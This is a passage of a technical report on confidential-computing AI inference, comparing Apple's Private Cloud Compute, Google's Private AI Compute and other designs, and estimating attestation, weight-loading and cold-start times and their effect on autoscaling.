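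An independent test found that the live service doesn't always match Apple's documents. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol, but they could reuse supposedly one-time access tokens two to five times. Apple's servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. These faults affect the tokens that authorize users, not node attestation or startup, but they are a good reason not to treat a published design as proof of what the servers do.

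Dittmar and colleagues also found that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. Apple's nodes therefore seem to need new weights rarely, which makes slow model loading easier to tolerate.

### Apple's service on Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwell models in confidential mode. Unlike Apple's own nodes, these servers therefore have to boot confidential VMs and initialise confidential GPUs.

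Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. For any component that could leak user data, attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors. This makes fraud by a single vendor harder, but a new server may need valid evidence and certificates from each vendor before it can join the fleet.

For security, Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate CVM that receives no outside input, and it recycles the shared inference software after a short lifetime. This separation might let a restarted engine use the keys without a complete new attestation. Apple doesn't specify the lifetime or whether recycling replaces a single process or a whole CVM.

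Recycling could take well under a second if it only replaced a small process that holds no weights. If it repeated the full 74.3-second cold start, it would use 2% of a server's time when done hourly and 12% when done every ten minutes. The difference matters for capacity, but users wouldn't notice the restarts in either case if Apple staggered them.

The service is also too new to provide much evidence about scaling. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple and Google were expanding it gradually as a preview through the summer and had not disclosed the regions or capacity involved.

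### Google Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute* is a similar service that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review it. The summary by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describes several groups of servers that run in CPU enclaves and pass requests to and from the TPUs. An enclave server joins the service as follows:

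1. Google publishes a hash of the server's program in a public ledger before the program handles any traffic.
2. The server starts and generates a key pair.
3. It sends its attestation evidence, which includes the public key, to Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network.
4. Borg Prime checks the evidence and signs a token for that key. The token is valid for a limited time.
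5. The server uses its key and token to prove its identity to the other servers.

According to Google's technical brief, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), a server that fails the check gets no credentials and can't connect to the others. Google also restricts the TPU nodes to attested workloads.

The user's device encrypts data with a long-lived public key that comes with its software, instead of checking a new server's evidence itself. The private key stays in a service called Keystore, which decrypts data for a front-end server only if that server has a valid token from Borg Prime. Google can therefore add or replace front-end servers without making users' devices fetch new keys. But users have to trust Google's internal check, and front-end servers depend on Keystore to open users' connections.

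| Service | Check before a server takes traffic | Check when a user connects | Where the key for users' data is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Apple inspects the hardware and issues a certificate | The device checks the certificate and the software | In the node, guarded by the Secure Enclave |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Apple records the hardware in a ledger | The device accepts only software that Apple has approved | In a separate CVM |
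| Google Private AI Compute | Borg Prime checks each enclave server | The device relies on Google's earlier check | In Keystore |

An internal verifier like Borg Prime avoids the rate limits and outages of Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services, though an outage of Borg Prime could stop new servers from joining. An internal verifier also gives users less independent assurance. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's original service and Google's because each company vouches for hardware it controls. Anderson and colleagues accept that Google as a whole could defeat the protection, for example by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens, but they found strong protection against individual insiders.

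NCC Group spent 100 person-days on its review and examined real code, so the review is better evidence than an announcement. However, Google paid for it, and its scope excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform under the enclave servers. It was a security review, so it isn't evidence of how quickly those servers start.

### Hosting other companies' models

Specialist hosts have less control over the hardware than Apple or Google. One such host, Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, runs every model in an enclave. Its benchmarks don't include startup times, but the company says the slow encrypted link matters when loading a terabyte of weights at startup.

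Some of Tinfoil's advice on faster inference also affects startup. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown in generating text in confidential mode. Skipping graph capture, which took at most 5.7 seconds of the ordinary cold start, therefore makes sense only for an instance that will stop again soon.

They also recommend spreading a model over fewer GPUs and running more copies of it. A large model handling one request at a time kept 59% of its ordinary throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. But with fewer GPUs, each has to load more of the model. If every GPU received 10 GB per second, copying a 500 GB model would take about 6 seconds on eight GPUs and 12.5 seconds on four.

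Red Hat names Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as a service that can keep a model owner's weights encrypted outside a verified TEE. In the design Red Hat is exploring with Tinfoil, both the model owner and the user must verify the server before it downloads the encrypted model.

Taken literally, this order would prevent the operator from loading a model before the first user arrives, and that user would wait for the entire load. A practical service should separate the two checks. The model owner could verify the server and release the key in advance, and each user could verify the server before sending a prompt.

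### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposal

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a design that separates the server's software from the model, but haven't published a deployment or any timings. The model owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. On the host, an unprotected program called the loader starts the enclave and checks that it is genuine. The enclave can communicate only through the loader, which it uses to fetch the encrypted weights and to request the key from the owner's key service. The weights are decrypted inside the enclave.

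The software in the enclave contains no secrets and isn't specific to one model, so an operator could boot and attest a pool of identical enclaves before knowing which models they will serve. When a request arrived, the enclave would still have to obtain the key, load the weights and prepare the engine for that model. A disadvantage of sharing the software is that its measurement doesn't identify the model. A user who wants to know which model is running would need additional evidence, such as a signed hash of the weights.

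The location of the key service affects how easily the system can scale:

- A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient and may already support attestation. But an attacker who took over the model owner's cloud account could change the release policy and decrypt the weights.
- A key server that the model owner runs avoids that risk. The owner has to build the attestation check, and new instances may have to reach the server over the internet.
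- A key service inside the inference enclave keeps the key within protected memory. On some platforms the enclave has no suitable permanent storage, so it has to stay on to avoid losing the key.

The research organisation RAND defines five security levels and designed the top two to resist theft by states and other highly capable attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that models at these two levels effectively need the key service inside the enclave. The most sensitive models would therefore be poor candidates for scaling to zero on platforms without suitable storage.

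For particularly risky models, the proposal also suggests keeping the key service offline until an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. The operator could then connect it automatically or by hand. If someone has to approve each connection, a key release that might take tens of milliseconds could take minutes, and longer at night. An owner who wants this protection should start instances in planned batches rather than in response to traffic.

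Each new version of the enclave software has a new measurement, which the key service must accept before that version can load a model. The owner must also remove old versions from the policy, because an attacker could otherwise start one with a known flaw and obtain the key. It makes sense to approve the new version first and remove the old one after the rollout, because an old instance that crashes during the rollout can't get its key back if its version has already been removed.

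One variant of the proposal would shorten loading by having the accelerator attest to the key service and receive the decryption key directly. The CPU would then only forward the encrypted weights instead of decrypting and re-encrypting them.

### Is attestation a one-time event?

NVIDIA says attestation is "typically a one-time startup event" and doesn't slow individual requests. This follows from how the system works, since generating text doesn't require a new hardware report. NVIDIA's accompanying benchmark covers only steady inference, so it doesn't test the claim. In that benchmark, a server with B300 GPUs lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode.

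The claim fits Google Private AI Compute well. Borg Prime checks an enclave server before it serves users, and again only when the server needs a new token or restarts. The claim also largely fits PCC on Apple's chips, although users' devices run a short check before they send data. The comparable check in *OpenPcc* took under two milliseconds. How well the claim fits PCC on Google Cloud depends on whether recycling the inference software triggers a new attestation.

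Short token lifetimes weaken the claim that attestation is "one-time" more than the claim about latency. *OpenPcc* uses five-minute tokens, so a server running all day needs 288 attestations. At about two seconds each, they take nearly ten minutes in total, but early renewal keeps users from waiting.

Frequent scaling is a more serious exception. Attestation from a cold start took 3.3 seconds in *OpenPcc*. At that speed, a service that scaled up from zero 50 times a day would spend only 165 seconds a day on attestation, but a user could be waiting each time.

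## A calculated startup budget and its meaning for autoscaling

No complete cold start of a confidential server is on record, so any estimate of its startup time has to combine separate experiments. For a 59 GiB model, boot, attestation and loading take about five minutes in total with vLLM's default loader and under 20 seconds with the fastest loader. Starting the inference engine can add another minute. An operator needs this total to decide how many servers to keep ready and whether shutting them all down is acceptable.

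### The formula

startup time = boot + GPU setup + attestation + key release + weight loading + engine start

On servers with NVSwitch, GPU setup includes activating a partition. Engine start covers the inference engine's startup work, such as importing libraries and compiling the model, but not loading weights.

Loading time depends on how much reading, decrypting and copying overlap. At the rates reported so far, GPT-OSS-120B (59 GiB, or 63.4 GB) takes 12.9 seconds to read from disk, 11.3 seconds to decrypt on one core and 5.6 seconds to copy to the GPU. Loading takes about 30 seconds if these steps run one after another, or about 13 seconds, the time of the slowest step, if they overlap perfectly.

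Yin and Wang measured two loading times for this model, 287.1 and 8.4 seconds, and both are outside that range. The 8.4-second run skipped decryption and probably read its files from memory or a faster disk.

### A budget for a 59 GiB model

The simplest budget uses three published timings:

| Stage | Default loader | Share | Best loader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot | 8.3 s | 2.8% | 8.3 s | 44% |
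| Attestation | 2.0 s | 0.7% | 2.0 s | 11% |
| Loading | 287.1 s | 96.5% | 8.4 s | 45% |
| Total | 297.4 s | | 18.7 s | |

These figures come from three different machines, so neither total was measured on a single server. Sabanic and colleagues timed the boot on an AMD server without a GPU, *OpenPcc* timed attestation on an Intel server with an H100, and Yin and Wang timed loading on an Intel server with B300s. Attestation takes two seconds in both columns, so its share of the total rises from 0.7% to 11% only because the loader is faster.

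Engine start is harder to estimate because nobody has timed it for this model in confidential mode. In Kim and colleagues' ordinary cold start of a 7-billion-parameter model, everything except loading took 67.4 seconds. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, report 20.3 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, including about a second of loading. Their server already had compiled code in its cache, which cut one part of compilation from 11–21 seconds to 3–6. They also used an older version of vLLM.

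| | Default loader | Best loader | Best loader, compiled code cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot, attestation and loading | 297.4 s | 18.7 s | 18.7 s |
| Engine start | 67.4 s | 67.4 s | 20.3 s |
| Total | 364.8 s | 86.1 s | 39.0 s |
| Attestation's share | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Total with partition activation (10–20 s) | 375–385 s | 96–106 s | 49–59 s |

With the best loader, engine start becomes the longest stage, taking 78% of the total time without cached code and 52% with it. At the upper end of its range, activating a GPU partition takes longer than booting and attesting combined.

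The budget still lacks several inputs:

| Missing input | What the budget uses | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boot of a large CVM with a GPU | A small CVM without one | About 15 s more, by interpolation for 234 GB on TDX |
| GPU reset and driver start in confidential mode | Zero | A fraction of a second to several seconds |
| Attestation straight after boot | The warm timing | 1.3 s more |
| Release of a model key | Zero | Probably tens of milliseconds |
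| Decryption of the stored weights | Zero | Up to 11.3 s on one core |
| Reading weights from cold storage | A run labelled "warm" | Up to 12.9 s at 4.9 GB/s |
| Engine start for this model in confidential mode | Smaller models on ordinary servers | Unknown |
| Finding a host and downloading the software image | Zero | Unknown |

A more cautious estimate would use 23 seconds for boot, 3.3 for attestation and 11.3 for decryption. With the best loader and no cached code, startup would then take about 113 seconds instead of 86.

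An operator could measure the engine's part of startup time with a few hours of data collection. Kabakibo and colleagues fitted a simple linear equation to each step of vLLM's startup, and the equations predicted the total for five new models to within about two seconds. The same method should work inside a CVM. They also found that startup usually kept only one or two processor cores fully busy, which should leave others free to decrypt weights. The operator would need to update the estimates often, since startup time varied more than fourfold across nine major vLLM releases.

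### From startup time to spare replicas

A replica is one complete copy of the server. While a new replica starts, demand keeps growing, and the operator needs enough ready replicas to cover the growth:

spare replicas = growth in demand (replicas per second) × startup time

Each time a spare goes into service, the operator starts another. The spares run out just as the first new replica becomes ready, and after that, new replicas arrive as fast as demand grows.

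If demand grows by four replicas per minute, a startup time of 297 seconds requires 20 spare replicas, and a startup time of 19 seconds requires two. Yin and Wang conclude that a scheduler can't treat confidential GPUs as elastic capacity when loading takes 287 seconds, but can when it takes 8.4 seconds. The second conclusion is too optimistic for a full cold start, because adding 67.4 seconds of engine start to the 19 seconds raises the requirement from two spares to six.

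The operator also has to notice that demand is growing. *InferScale* (2026) reports that an image-recognition service on Kubernetes took 60 to 90 seconds to respond to a rise in load, although a new server needed only 21 seconds to get ready. The remaining 40 to 70 seconds presumably went on collecting metrics, detecting that they had crossed a threshold and creating the replicas. This delay belongs in the formula too:

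| Startup | Spares at four replicas per minute | With 40 s to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Default loader, without engine start (297.4 s) | 20 | 23 |
| Best loader, without engine start (18.7 s) | 2 | 4 |
| Default loader, with engine start (364.8 s) | 25 | 27 |
| Best loader, with engine start (86.1 s) | 6 | 9 |

A fast-starting service therefore gains a lot from better monitoring, while a slow one should fix its loader first.

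### Is the formula adequate for bursty traffic?

Multiplying the growth rate by the startup time amounts to forecasting demand one startup time ahead. In *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, Liu and Hu (2026) tested such forecasts in a simulation with bursty traffic modelled on Alibaba's. Replicas took 180 seconds to start, and the target was a first token within two seconds.

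| Autoscaler | Requests that missed the target | Average replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the request rate | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| Reacts to the token rate | 20.9% | 4.8 |
| Forecasts the token rate one startup time ahead | 1.4% | 9.9 |
| Forecasts with a safety margin | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| Fixed number, chosen with hindsight | 0.2% | 8.0 |

Liu and Hu call the forecast the most important factor. But it also doubled the number of replicas, so part of the improvement came from extra capacity. They did try other thresholds for the reactive autoscalers, but any that missed few requests used nearly as many replicas as a generous fixed fleet.

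In a small test on real A100 GPUs with an artificial startup delay of 60 seconds, missed targets fell from 63.5% with the reactive autoscaler to 3.7% with the forecasting one. Here too, forecasting doesn't explain the whole improvement. The forecasting autoscaler counted running and waiting requests, while the reactive one counted only waiting requests and so had to let a queue form before it acted.

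The growth rate should be measured in tokens, because long prompts use far more capacity than short ones. At eight requests per second, lengthening the simulated prompts from 128 to 4,096 tokens raised the 95th-percentile wait for the first token from 40 to 693 milliseconds.

A sudden jump in demand is a different problem, because it can't be predicted from recent growth. *TokenScale* (2025) found that bursts in production traces exceeded the available capacity even when the operator had provisioned more than the average load required. It also simulates a burst in which traffic doubles for four seconds. A replica that takes 18.7 seconds to start would not be ready until after such a burst had ended. If requests can't wait, the operator needs enough ready replicas for the whole jump, however fast new ones start. This could be expensive, because Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks of 2 to 20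 times the average load in public traces.

Even traffic with no growth at all can cause waiting. If a service turns servers off whenever they are idle, random variation will regularly leave it with too few. Williams, Wang and Harchol-Balter (2025), in *An Upper Bound on the M/M/k Queue With Deterministic Setup Times*, derive an approximation for the average wait. Without a second term that is usually small when many servers are running, it is:

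average wait ≈ 0.63 × startup time / √(average number of busy servers)

With 100 busy servers, the average wait is 18.6 seconds if startup takes 297.4 seconds, and 1.2 seconds if startup takes 18.7 seconds. The spare-replica formula would give zero spares in both cases because demand isn't growing.

The approximation describes servers that handle one request at a time and turn off as soon as they are idle. Inference engines process many requests together and normally stay on for a while when idle, so the numbers don't apply to them directly. Williams and colleagues also prove their bounds only for startup times at least 100 times as long as the average request, so the bounds don't cover most language-model requests on the faster server.

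The formula therefore gives a minimum for steady growth. An operator should add the detection delay to the startup time, then add a margin for random variation and for the largest jump it is willing to absorb.

### When scaling to zero pays

*GearUp* (2026), a system for serverless inference, chooses how long to keep an idle server, *D*, by minimising this cost:

*D* × idle cost per second + cost of a cold start × probability that the next request comes later than *D*

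This slightly overstates the idle cost, because it charges for all of *D* even if a request arrives sooner. If the operator counts only the time actually spent idle, and requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, the best choice is all or nothing. The server should stay on if:

average gap between requests × idle cost per second < cost of one cold start

A cold start uses GPU time and makes the user wait, and both grow with startup time. Suppose that a GPU costs $3.60 an hour, or $0.001 per second, and that the operator would pay $0.01 to spare a user one second of waiting. Keeping the server on is then cheaper if the average gap between requests is shorter than 11 times the startup time. That limit is about 16 minutes for a startup time of 86.1 seconds and 67 minutes for one of 364.8 seconds.

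The value of a user's time varies greatly between applications. *Custom Keep-Alive Cache Policies* (2026) argues that customers probably know what a cold start costs them but know less about when requests will arrive. It proposes that each customer report that cost as a single number, and that the platform learn from the traffic how long to keep idle instances running.

Real requests also come in clusters, so a timeout is more useful than the all-or-nothing rule suggests. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replayed a week of requests to 223 little-used model services at Ant Group, which together held 1,100 GPUs. When a service's GPUs were released after 60 seconds without a request, the typical release lasted about a minute. Yet 59% of the released GPU time fell in idle periods longer than an hour.

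They then calculated how much GPU time the services could release without breaking various promises about latency:

| Promise to users | 5 s to recover | 60 s | 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait rises by less than 2 s | 46.5% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| At most 1% of requests are delayed | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Fewer than half are delayed, and at most 0.5% wait over 90 s | 47.7% | 42.5% | 7.8% |

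A confidential server with the default loader would do worse than the last column shows. One that starts in 86 seconds just meets the 90-second limit, and activating a GPU partition would push it over. Scaling to zero is therefore practical mainly for users who can wait a minute or more.

These percentages are upper limits, because the replay chose the best timeout for each service after seeing its traffic. Real waits can also be longer than the recovery time. When ModelLess ran on a real server, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 10 to 11 seconds to produce a first token, because another model had to leave the GPU first.

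### Four ways to keep a server warm

The table compares four policies, using the budget with the best loader and no cached code:

| Policy | Startup time left | Reserved while idle | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything on demand | 86 s | Nothing | Fresh attestation before every key release |
| Keep a booted, attested CVM without a model | 76 s | GPU and CVM | No weights or model key in memory, but the attestation ages |
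| Keep the weights in protected CPU memory | About 6 s | GPU, CVM and memory for the weights | Decrypted weights stay in the CVM |
| Keep the model on the GPU | None | GPU and CVM | Decrypted weights stay in GPU memory |

Keeping a CVM running with no model loaded saves only ten seconds in this budget. It would save more if the CVM were large or the server had to activate a GPU partition. The operator could also import the engine's libraries and initialise CUDA in advance, which would save about 15 seconds more with vLLM. However, other customers couldn't use the rest of the GPU while the prepared engine waited, as they could on an ordinary server.

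Keeping the weights in CPU memory makes startup much faster on ordinary servers. In the ModelLess tests, Shi and colleagues woke a 373 GB model on eight GPUs in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with 244 to 277 seconds for a cold start. *PhOSv1* (2026) reports an average of 4.9 seconds to wake a sleeping vLLM model and 24.4 seconds to start one cold. Both methods also preserve the engine's compiled state. The six seconds in the table covers only copying GPT-OSS-120B over the encrypted link with one CUDA context. Nobody has tested waking a model in confidential mode.

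Sleeping models need a lot of CPU memory. The ModelLess server used about 1.5 TB for two models and their caches, and making the first copy of the large model's weights took 80 to 108 seconds. A CVM with that much memory would probably boot slowly too.

The limit on CUDA contexts could be another obstacle. The 23 sleeping models in *PhOSv1* each had their own context, but NVIDIA's first confidential Hopper software allowed only 18. PhOSv1 avoids this by sharing one context among the models, which also cuts their GPU memory use from 25.7 to 0.5 GiB. But in confidential mode, copies within one context can't run in parallel.

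ModelLess saves money by lending a sleeping model's GPU to another model. Models can share a confidential GPU this way only if they are inside the same CVM. If an owner has a single model, keeping its weights in CPU memory still reserves the GPU, and users wait longer than if the weights had stayed on the GPU. That owner's choice is therefore between starting the model on demand and leaving it on the GPU. The two intermediate policies suit an owner with many models. A pool of empty CVMs can also help a host with many customers, because each CVM can load whichever customer's model is needed next.

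A more cautious operator could keep the encrypted file in memory instead of the decrypted weights, delete the key while the model sleeps and request it again at wake-up. Attestation, decryption and copying would then take about 19 seconds if they ran one after another. The owner could refuse to release the key if the machine no longer met the owner's policy.

Long-running instances have two further limitations. NVIDIA's *Hopper Confidential Computing GA Release Notes* say that key rotation isn't supported for a single Blackwell GPU that uses a bounce buffer, so replacing the session keys presumably requires a restart. An operator also can't suspend an instance by cancelling the GPU's ready state. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide*, cancelling that state makes the driver fail to load, and only resetting the whole VM fixes this.

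### What has to be repeated after a change

| What changes | Steps to repeat | What the operator can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | GPU reset, boot, GPU setup, attestation, key release, loading and engine start; partition activation if the tenant needs a different partition | The confidential mode setting and encrypted files on the host |
| Model, with the same owner and CVM | Key release, loading, compilation, memory profiling and graph capture | The booted CVM, the GPU session and any attestation token still valid |
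| Software in the measured image | Boot, GPU setup, attestation against the new measurements, and all later steps | Encrypted weights, and compiled code if it is still compatible |

The GPU needs a reset between tenants, so a host can't reassign a CVM from one customer to another without repeating the whole startup.

Old compiled code may not work after a software update, so Kim and colleagues label each stored compilation result with the GPU type, the versions of the engine, compiler and libraries, and the relevant engine settings. A server reuses a result only if all of these match its own.

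An update also requires every replica to go through a full startup. If an operator restarts 100 replicas in batches of ten, the rollout takes about 14 minutes at 86 seconds per batch, or about an hour at 365 seconds. To maintain full capacity throughout, the operator needs ten spare replicas in addition to those kept for growth in demand.
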